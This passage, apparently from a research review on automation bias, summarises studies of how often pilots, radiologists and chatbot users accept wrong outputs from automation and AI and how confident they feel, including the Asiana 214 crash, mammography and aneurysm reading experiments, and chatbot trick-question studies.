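An airliner has at least two pilots, so one might catch what the other misses. Skitka (2000) tested this in *Automation bias and errors* by comparing individuals with two-person crews. The 144 participants were again students, with 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one person flew and pressed the buttons. Both were responsible for watching the instruments, but the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

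The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Skitka's account does not give the total number of events, but this experiment had half as many trials as the first, so the aid's error rate was probably about twice as high. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31 percent) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54 percent). Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure. As before, these are false acceptance rates without confidence ratings.

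If two people each miss 31 percent of events independently, both will miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, or 0.6 events out of six instead of 1.85. With 48 crews of each size, a benefit that large would very likely have shown up, although a small one might not have. The second person therefore added much less than an independent check would.

One likely reason is that both members of the pair relied on the same aid, so when it gave no alert, neither had a prompt to look. Another is social loafing, people's tendency to put in less effort when they share a task. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations from the simpler possibility that the co-pilots were busy doing multiplication.

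Professional crews have far more training than students in how to divide the work, so results from students may not apply to them. A parallel study at NASA Ames found that professional pilots in two-person crews still made both kinds of error. But the study included no pilots flying alone, so it could not show whether the second pilot helped.

### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, came in too low and too slowly at San Francisco and struck a seawall. Three passengers died and more than 200 people were injured. Three pilots were in the cockpit: a trainee who was flying, an instructor who was monitoring him, and an observer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the pilots came to misunderstand what the automation was doing.

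The autopilot steers the plane and controls its climb or descent, while the autothrottle adjusts engine thrust and can hold a chosen speed. Each has several modes, and the mode determines how it responds to a given setting. Late in the approach, the plane was too high. According to *Asiana 214*, from the aviation news outlet AIN, the crew had already set 3,000 feet in the control panel as the altitude to climb to if they had to abandon the landing.

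| What the trainee did | What the automation did | What the pilots noticed or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change" in order to descend faster | Began a climb, because the plane was below the selected altitude | The trainee did not call out the new mode, and the instructor was probably attending to the flaps |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle | The autothrottle switched to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed | None of the three pilots noted the switch |
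| Pitched the nose down to descend faster | The autothrottle did not maintain the approach speed | All three believed that it would |

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01* gives the details about the callout and the flaps. Roger Cox, the board's operational factors investigator on the case, writes that all three pilots told investigators shortly after the accident that the autothrottle should have engaged automatically and kept the selected speed. They could have seen from the airspeed display that it had not.

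Cox stresses that the automation "worked exactly as designed". Unlike the simulator's fire alert, it had not given the pilots a false message. The pilots were wrong about what it would do. The result was much like an omission error, because nobody took over the thrust while they assumed the autothrottle was handling it. The presence of two other pilots didn't help, which is consistent with the crew experiment, though one flight can't show how often a second or third pilot catches such a mistake.

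It is less clear that the trainee was confident. According to UPI's *NTSB* (2013), he told investigators that he believed the autothrottle was "always working", even in HOLD. But when asked about his confidence in his knowledge of the system, he said "he was not so confident because he felt he should study more". He also said he was very stressed. He relied completely on an assumption he never thought to question, but he knew that he did not understand the system well, so his error is hard to describe as an illusion of explanatory depth.

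The trainee gave these answers after the crash, and the phantom memories are a reason to be cautious about what pilots recall of their own thinking. But the belief was understandable. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB's list of contributing factors included inadequate descriptions of these complex systems in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, as well as the crew's nonstandard communication, poor supervision by the instructor and fatigue.

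Pilots had made fatal mistakes about modes before. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains near Strasbourg. Its crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the active mode their setting of "–33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. Mosier points out that the cockpit looks very similar in the two modes. A pilot who checked only the number would have seen the one he intended.

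### How often does this happen in flight?

None of this evidence gives a rate per flight. That rate has two parts:

False acceptances per flight = wrong outputs per flight × false acceptance rate

Simulator experiments can estimate the false acceptance rate only for the errors that the researchers chose to plant, and they cannot show how often those errors occur in real flights. Suppose false fire alerts occurred once in 100,000 flights and every pilot obeyed them. The false acceptance rate would be 100 percent, but there would be only one needless engine shutdown per 100,000 flights.

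Accident investigators can trace in detail how a misunderstanding led to a crash, as the NTSB did, because flight recorders show what the automation did and surviving pilots can say what they thought it was doing. But investigators do not study the flights on which a crew held the same false belief about HOLD, noticed the falling speed and pushed the levers forward, so they cannot say how often the misunderstanding occurs or how often it ends badly.

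Incident reports fill part of this gap, since airlines must report many events that fall short of an accident. A review for Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, drew on reports from 2002 and 2003 and on interviews with training staff and inspectors. It found much evidence that crews were becoming dependent on automation, and concluded that the automation's high reliability made it harder to monitor. The reviewers said that their search of the incident database needed refining. Even a better search would miss any mistake that the crew never noticed.

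## How often do radiologists accept wrong AI readings?

Researchers can measure false acceptance more easily in radiology than in aviation. They can show the same scan to many readers, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up often reveals the right answer. When neither is available, they can compare readers' answers with those of an expert panel.

Most of this research concerns mammograms, X-rays of the breast. A standard examination has two views of each breast, and the radiologist looks for lumps, specks of calcium and distorted tissue that might be cancer. Many radiologists record their conclusion on a scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), which has five categories for a finished reading of a patient without known cancer:

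| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing to report | Routine screening |
| 2 | A finding that is clearly harmless | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably harmless | Another scan in a few months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy |
| 5 | Very likely cancer | Biopsy |

Confusing categories 1 and 2 makes no difference to the patient, whereas confusing 3 and 4 can lead to a needless biopsy or a late diagnosis.

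### A simulated AI with planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The table combines the study's results with details of the readers' experience from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

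| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's was wrong. The inexperienced readers were also the most biased towards suggestions that were too high, averaging 4.0 on the study's measure of that bias, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 for the other two groups.

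These results are close to false acceptance rates, but a reader could have rejected an incorrect 4 from the AI and still chosen an incorrect 2. The false acceptance rate was therefore at most 80 percent in the least experienced group, 75 percent in the middle group and 55 percent in the most experienced group.

The study also had no unaided round, so it cannot show how many of the 12 mammograms the readers would have rated wrongly by themselves. They may have missed quite a few, because the exact category is hard to get right. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) matched the experts' category only 46.6 percent of the time when they read mammograms unaided. If Dratsch's inexperienced readers were about that good, the drop from 80 to 20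 percent would reflect both a 33-point gain from right suggestions and a 27-point loss from wrong ones.

A later experiment with subtler errors found a lower rate of false acceptance. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, and his colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The researchers shifted 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category, so its error rate was probably at least about that high. When the radiologists saw a shifted recommendation before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings, or 36 percent. The rate was 42 percent for the two least experienced readers and 30 percent for the two most experienced.

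In other cases, the radiologists gave their own reading before seeing the shifted recommendation. They then abandoned a correct reading for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 readings, or 34 percent. Neither rate measures how sure they felt.

### Trusting the AI and doubting oneself

According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced readers in the study by Dratsch and colleagues gave the AI's accuracy a median score of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at BI-RADS ratings a median of 2. They were less confident in their own ratings than the other groups, and Dratsch and colleagues suggested that this lower confidence might make them more likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions.

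But a reader who doubts her own skill can still reasonably feel sure of a wrong AI reading because she thinks highly of the AI. Another reader with the same scores for confidence in herself and in the AI might have had misgivings about a particular scan and followed the AI anyway. The scores measure only general confidence, so they can't be used to distinguish these two readers.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, asked 20 residents about their confidence after every case. The residents read 15 written case descriptions, without images, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw one version of each case, and overall half the estimates were wrong.

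| | Right next step chosen, right estimate | Right next step chosen, wrong estimate | Median confidence in a right estimate (1–5) | Median confidence in a wrong estimate (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 4 | 3 |
| 10 advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 5 | 1 |

The advanced residents recognised and ignored the wrong estimates. The early-stage residents were only somewhat less confident in wrong estimates than in right ones, and they chose the wrong next step more than half the time when the estimate was wrong.

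However, they were not usually sure that those estimates were right. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for at most a quarter of the wrong estimates, but chose the wrong next step in 55 percent of those cases, so more than half of the wrong decisions came with a rating of 3 or lower. Some of these decisions may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since early-stage residents chose wrongly in 23 percent of cases even when its estimate was right.

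### False marks on healthy arteries

An aneurysm is a weak, bulging spot in an artery that can burst. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries. Commercial software had put at least one false mark on ten of the scans and only correct marks on the other ten. The radiologists read every scan both with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. In each session they had the software for only some of the scans, so the order of the sessions can't explain the results, though it might in the mammography study by Taib and colleagues.

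The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (an aneurysm is certainly not present) to 4 (certainly present), so each rating included both their diagnosis and their certainty. Each group of three readers made 30 ratings of the healthy places that the software had marked.

| Readers | Rated "certainly not present" without the software | Rated "certainly not present" with the software |
|---|---|---|
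| 3 inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| 3 moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| 3 very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The inexperienced readers, residents with a year or less of training in brain imaging, recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false marks, compared with 9 of the same places when they read without the software. The changes in the other groups were small enough to be due to chance.

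Most of the ratings that rose had started at 1. In those cases, a false mark made a radiologist less sure of a correct answer, which is different from making someone sure of a wrong one. Ordering another MRI is also what a doctor in doubt would do. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up the software's marks even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. They would be accepting an output without believing it, like the Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred to follow risk scores they did not find especially reliable.

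The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software. They found 69 percent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81 to 66 percent, although with so few readings that difference could be due to chance.

### Residents who changed only their confidence

The ten residents in the study by Cîrlig and colleagues had 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging. They read 112 mammography examinations, rating each breast separately and stating their confidence from 1 to 5, for a total of 2,230 readings. Four weeks later they saw the scans again, along with their earlier answers and the output of commercial AI software, which reported no findings or a low, medium or high level of suspicion.

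The researchers planted no errors. They compared the residents' ratings, rather than the software's, with those of two experts, so the results give neither an error rate for the software nor a false acceptance rate. They do show what happened to confidence:

| | First reading, without AI | Second reading, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 4 or 5 | 70.0% | 81.3% |
| Same BI-RADS category as the experts | 46.6% | 47.6% |

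The increase in agreement with the experts could easily be due to chance, but the increase in confidence was too large and consistent for that. At the second reading, 81.3 percent of ratings were confident but only 47.6 percent matched the experts' ratings, so at least 33.7 percent were both confident and different from the experts'. Many of those differences were harmless, since 90 percent of ratings were within one category of the experts'.

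Some of the added confidence may have been deserved. Residents put 82.3 percent of the breasts that experts had placed in category 4 or 5 into those categories, up from 72.0 percent, with almost no change in false alarms. It is also unclear how much of the added confidence came from the AI, because no group did a second reading without it. People may feel surer when they see a scan a second time with their earlier answer beside it.

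In 325 readings (14.6 percent), the residents changed their confidence but not their BI-RADS category. They had to give a reason, and for 271 of these changes (83.4 percent) they said that they trusted the AI more than their initial judgment. They said for only 18 that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked.

The residents kept their own category in every one of these cases, so they had not let the AI overrule them. The only other option on the form was "other/unclear". A resident who felt surer because the AI agreed with her had no option for that, and may have picked trust in the AI as the nearest fit. Feeling surer when a second source agrees is reasonable if that source does not tend to make the same mistakes. Cîrlig and colleagues call the pattern possible "passive reassurance" and say that their design cannot confirm automation bias.

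### When the AI marks a diseased scan as clear

A false mark at least gives the radiologist something to examine. If the AI misses a tumour, the radiologist has to find it without help, and may search less carefully because the AI found nothing.

Researchers saw signs of the problem with older software, called computer-aided detection, which also marked suspicious parts of mammograms. *The message matters* summarises experiments by Kunar, Drew and others in which correct marks helped people find cancers. But when the software failed to mark a cancer, or marked the wrong place, people missed more cancers than they did with no software at all. These results don't show how confident people were in their readings.

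Taib and colleagues found the same pattern with current software, which left 14 of the 40 cancers in their test unmarked. AuntMinnie reports that readers spent a median of 25 seconds on scans with no marks and 34 seconds on scans with four or more. They may have searched the unmarked scans less thoroughly, but they may also have finished sooner because they had no marks to look at.

The evidence on false marks is less consistent. In the older research, false marks led readers to call back more healthy women. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers called back fewer, and the researchers suggested that software makers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers because readers may dismiss false marks. But those readers were very experienced. False marks strongly affected the residents in the aneurysm study, so a hospital where trainees do much of the reading can't assume that its readers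 will dismiss false marks.

That aneurysm test included no scans on which the software had missed an aneurysm. But many of the readers showed little concern about what the software might have missed, and told Kim and colleagues that its makers must have designed it to miss very little.

Their attitude makes sense, because an "all clear" is usually right when disease is rare. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that 2 percent of people have a brain aneurysm, and that software of this kind detects 91.2 percent of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5 percent of healthy scans. On 1,000 scans, that works out as follows:

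| | Aneurysm | No aneurysm | Share of these outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks something | 18 | 162 | 90% |
| Software gives an "all clear" | 2 | 818 | 0.2% |

A radiologist who uses such software for a year will learn that its marks need checking and that its "all clear" is almost never wrong. She can accept every "all clear", be justifiably 99.8 percent sure each time, and still miss both of the aneurysms that the software missed. In Taib and colleagues' test, by contrast, only six of the 60 scans were normal ones that the software had correctly left unmarked, and it had missed a cancer on 14.

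People would miss some of the cancers that software misses even if they worked without it. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists diagnosed 115 tissue slides from the larynx with and without AI, in random order. The AI labelled six of the 39 slides with invasive cancer (15 percent) as something less serious. When the pathologists read those six slides with the AI, they failed to diagnose cancer in 19 of 48 readings (40 percent).

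But the same pathologist had correctly diagnosed the cancer unaided in only five of those 19 readings. The other 14 were probably just hard to read, since the slides that pathologists also missed unaided all showed tissue cut at a slant. A study without the unaided round would have made the AI look much more harmful. Overall, the pathologists diagnosed 88.8 percent of the invasive cancers with the AI and 82.7 percent without it.

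### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

In the largest of these experiments on individual readers, radiologists appeared to rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without AI. Both the AI and the radiologists estimated the probability that each kind of abnormality was present. The researchers used the average opinion of five specialists as the correct answer.

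The AI was better than 78 percent of the radiologists at telling patients who had an abnormality from those who did not, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. When they could see the predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3 percent, a modest shift given that the AI outperformed most of them.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the evidence. The model uses odds, meaning the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

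log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. An ideal reader, who also allows for any overlap between the AI's evidence and her own, gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and her own (d). Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias if b is larger than d, and "automation neglect" if b is smaller, as it was for their radiologists.

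The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 4, or 20 percent, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, the odds should rise to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight (b = 0.5 and d = 1) only doubles the odds, to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. But the AI's prediction may be based on the same shadow on the X-ray that she had already taken into account. If it should therefore multiply the odds by only 1.5, the correct probability is 27 percent, and she has moved too far towards the AI despite giving it too little weight.

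This helps explain why the AI improved some readings and made others worse. Radiologists did better when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality and worse when it gave an intermediate one. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure without it, but it worsened the readings of those who were already confident that an abnormality was absent. The residents in Cîrlig and colleagues' study could have become too confident when the AI agreed with them if they made the same mistake and treated its agreement as an independent second opinion.

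Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists give to AI across all cases, including those where it is right, so their findings do not contradict the high false acceptance rates in the mammography experiments. There is no false acceptance rate for the chest X-rays because the AI gave probabilities, and a prediction of 40 percent is not simply right or wrong.

Radiologists may also be more sceptical of AI than of one another. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) looked at second readers, who give another opinion after a first reading. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8 percent compared with 85.0 percent, because the AI raised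 more false alarms. These figures also don't measure how confident the readers were.

### Why a screening trial found a benefit

The strongest evidence that AI helps in breast screening comes from a randomised trial in Sweden with 105,934 women, whose final results Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026. Half of the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the others, AI software rated the risk, one radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones. The radiologists could also see the software's marks. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the main results:

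| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all these cancers that radiologists found at screening. The radiologists did better with the AI despite doing 44 percent fewer readings. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and the difference in cancers that appeared between screenings could be due to chance.

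These figures describe the whole procedure, so they don't include a false acceptance rate for the cancers the software missed. They also don't measure how sure the radiologists were. Radiologists may well have been more likely to overlook those cancers than they would have been without AI. Overall sensitivity can still rise if the software misses few enough cancers.

For example, suppose that readers find 74 percent of cancers without the software's marks and 84 percent with them, and that on cancers the software misses, the share they find falls from 71 to 39 percent, as in Taib and colleagues' study. The table shows how many of 100 cancers readers would find if the software missed 10 of them, and if it missed 35, the proportion in that study.

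| Cancers found | Software misses 10: without AI | Software misses 10: with AI | Software misses 35: without AI | Software misses 35: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among those the software marks | 67 | 76 | 48 | 55 |
| Among those it misses | 7 | 4 | 25 | 14 |
| Total | 74 | 80 | 73 | 69 |

The readers respond to the software in the same way in both examples, but they find more cancers with it in the first and fewer in the second. Taib and colleagues' test contained so many of the software's errors that its result can't show whether the software does more good than harm in ordinary screening.

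The share of patients with cancer also differed. About 7 in every 1,000 women in the Swedish trial had a cancer detected at or between screenings, whereas 40 of the 60 mammograms in Taib and colleagues' test showed cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) investigated whether a high share of cancers in itself changes how radiologists read. But a test can include many cancers without making AI look harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers assessed 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were better at distinguishing those with cancer from those without when they used commercial AI.

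Simulated AI may also mislead people more than real AI does. Real software tends to fail on difficult scans, many of which the reader would have got wrong anyway, as the larynx slides show. A researcher who invents wrong suggestions can attach them to easy scans, which the reader would have got right without the AI. But readers may reject an invented error on an easy scan because it is too obvious, so whether simulated AI misleads people more or less than real AI depends on which errors the researcher chooses.

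Finally, the studies count different things as mistakes. If a radiologist follows an AI suggestion of category 1 when the right answer is 2, that counts as an error in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but it would make no difference in the Swedish trial because neither category leads to further tests.

Even where AI has improved screening, the benefit depends on the software continuing to miss few cancers. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may not notice if its performance changes after a software update. If an update made the software miss 35 percent of cancers instead of 10, and the radiologists relied on it as before, they would find 69 of every 100 cancers instead of 80.

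## How sure are people of the wrong chatbot answers they accept?

Radiologists have years of training in the readings they check, but people who ask a chatbot a question often can't answer it themselves, so they may have to judge its reply mostly by how plausible it sounds. Several experiments have recorded whether people in this position accept wrong answers and how confident they feel.

### Trick questions with planted errors

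In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants answered seven such questions and could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on each one. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, always with a short explanation.

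In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. The second figure is a false acceptance rate and does not measure confidence.

People would have got many of those questions wrong anyway, often by giving the same tempting answer. Participants without the chatbot answered 45.8 percent of questions correctly. Those with it answered 31.5 percent correctly when it was set to be wrong, about 14 points lower. They consulted it on only 53 percent of those questions, so it must have lowered their accuracy by about 27 points on the ones where they did. Of every 80 wrong chatbot answers that people followed, roughly 27 replaced an answer they would have got right.

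After the last question, participants rated their overall confidence, which averaged 65.3 percent without the chatbot and 77.0 percent with it. Some of that increase was justified, because the chatbot's right answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt. Overall accuracy was about 51 percent with the chatbot and 46 percent without. But confidence rose by about 12 points and accuracy by only about 5, so overconfidence grew from about 20 points to about 26. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident than the others.

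In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked 450 people to rate their confidence after every question, because one rating for seven questions can't show how sure someone was of a particular wrong answer. Confidence averaged 82.2 percent when the chatbot was available and 77.5 percent on one question where it was not. Confidence did not differ significantly between questions where the chatbot was set to be right and questions where it was set to be wrong.

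Confidence still predicted accuracy to some extent. For each extra 10 points of confidence, the odds that an answer was right were 22 percent higher. At that rate, if answers given with 70 percent confidence were right half the time, answers given with 90 percent confidence would be right about 60 percent of the time.

These two findings are compatible. A person who has worked out the answer may be very sure of it whatever the chatbot says. Someone who copies the chatbot's answer may be a little less sure, but equally so whether it is right or wrong. Her doubt would then reflect how she reached the answer rather than whether the chatbot had erred.

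### Time limits, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. On a question without the chatbot, 32.6 percent of them answered correctly, compared with 46.9 percent of those who had no limit. The time limit did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong answers from the chatbot. The false acceptance rate was 72.3 percent with the limit and 74.6 percent without it.

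The time limit did more harm to people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer. People under the limit rejected it and gave the right answer in only 6.2 percent of cases, about 12 points less often than people without the limit. They more often rejected it and still got the question wrong. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which probably explains part of this.

In the third experiment, about half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every question whether they had been right. The table compares the two groups on questions where participants consulted the chatbot.

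| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed (false acceptance rate) | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Right answers followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |

People who got pay and feedback became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. These percentages correspond to a rise in d′ from about 0.3 to 1.2. They also did much better on the question without the chatbot (64.2 percent correct compared with 42.4), so they were probably working harder in general. Everyone in the group got both pay and feedback, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Their confidence did not change significantly.

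Shaw and Nave call their finding "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count every wrong answer that someone followed as a case of it, but following an answer doesn't show how much a person thought about it. A participant who read the explanation, checked the arithmetic badly and came away convinced would count too. The planted answers were also ones that many people find convincing even when no AI suggests them, so people might resist a wrong answer more if it clashed with their first impression.

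### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants could not get credit for admitting they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines whether people still decline to answer when they can ask an AI. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Little online text mentions such details, so language models tend to make up an answer, and the model used here, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

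In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent of the time. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44 and 3 percent.

The second experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 after every question. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

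| | No stakes, no AI | No stakes, AI | Stakes, no AI | Stakes, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Without stakes, people without the AI were on average about as confident as they were accurate, while people with it were overconfident by about 66 points. The low confidence of people who declined to answer explains little of the difference. Even if everyone without the AI who declined had reported zero confidence, average confidence in the remaining answers would have been only about 36.

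These figures also give a rough minimum for how confident people were in their wrong answers. Around 90 percent of responses were wrong when participants had the AI and nothing was at stake. Even if they had rated their confidence in every right answer at 100, their confidence in the wrong ones would have averaged about 73. Most of the wrong answers probably came from the AI, because participants consulted it on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. Marcoccia and colleagues did not report how many wrong answers were given above any particular confidence level, so a rate of confident false acceptance is not available.

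Asking people how confident they were may have changed their behavior. Those without the AI declined to answer less often in this experiment than in the others, perhaps because a confidence scale made guessing seem more acceptable. When Marcoccia and colleagues dropped the confidence ratings in their third experiment, people with neither the AI nor stakes declined 32 percent of the time. The AI still reduced this to 2 percent, and reminding people of the stakes before every question raised it only to 8 percent.

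In a fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared without people asking for it, as summaries do in many search engines. When nothing was at stake, people declined to answer 1 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent when there was no AI. Only 7 percent of responses were correct, compared with 27 percent without the AI.

### What an AI that is nearly always wrong can show

When an AI is usually right, people who consult it have good reason to answer more questions and feel surer of their answers, so it is hard to tell how much of their added confidence is justified. Marcoccia and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI had almost nothing useful to offer. Correct answers became less common, so some participants must have given up answers they knew, or could have guessed, for the AI's wrong ones.

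Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the results. The tool was unreliable, but the participants got no feedback and had no way of knowing this. Like the people who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues, they could reasonably have expected the AI to be about as accurate as usual. The experiment shows how misplaced people's confidence can be when their general experience of AI misleads them about a particular kind of question.

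The rates also do not apply to ordinary use, where AI is wrong less often and so a smaller share of the answers people accept is wrong. People might also decline to answer more often if they had seen the AI make obvious mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the advice is usually right. They also tried the questions on more capable models, including GPT-5.5, and these were often correct on all but the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

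### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in these experiments had little reason to investigate what the AI told them, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked people to investigate at length. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain to check answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Each checker had 48 questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 was wrong on 25 percent of the questions, and the checkers knew only that it was right most of the time.

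For each question, the checkers estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, and gave a new estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and estimated again. Half of them also had a list of points to look into that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

Each checker spent about 16 hours on research, at 20 minutes per question. Afterwards, they favoured the right answer 74 percent of the time, or 73 percent if they had the list. They would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave them.

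They rejected about as many of the chatbot's right answers as wrong ones, so their rejections had little effect on their score. For instance, a checker who rejected 20 percent of the wrong answers and 8 percent of the right ones would score 74 percent.

Checkers grew more confident in GPT-4's answers after reading them and again after doing research, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less overall for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Recchia and colleagues report these changes as average log odds, which do not show how many wrong answers people accepted with high confidence.

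The checkers' written comments suggest how research made them more confident in wrong answers. One checker researched a medical question, found nothing that specifically disputed GPT-4's answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

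Finding no contradiction is a legitimate reason to be more confident in an answer if the search would probably have exposed a wrong one. Suppose a checker starts out 75 percent sure of an answer, and her search never contradicts a correct answer. If she finds no contradiction, she should become 88 percent sure if the search would expose 60 percent of wrong answers, but only 77 percent sure if it would expose 10 percent of them.

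A checker who ignores no evidence can still be overconfident because she overestimates how good her search was. These checkers had no training in surgery or Lojban to help them recognize a good search. GPT-4's lists were little help either. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, specialists who reviewed the lists thought only 39 percent of the points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

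*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, also describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The chatbot had answered exactly one of each person's four questions wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand. Participants typically gave the chatbot's answer a probability of 53 percent before the conversation and 81 percent afterwards.

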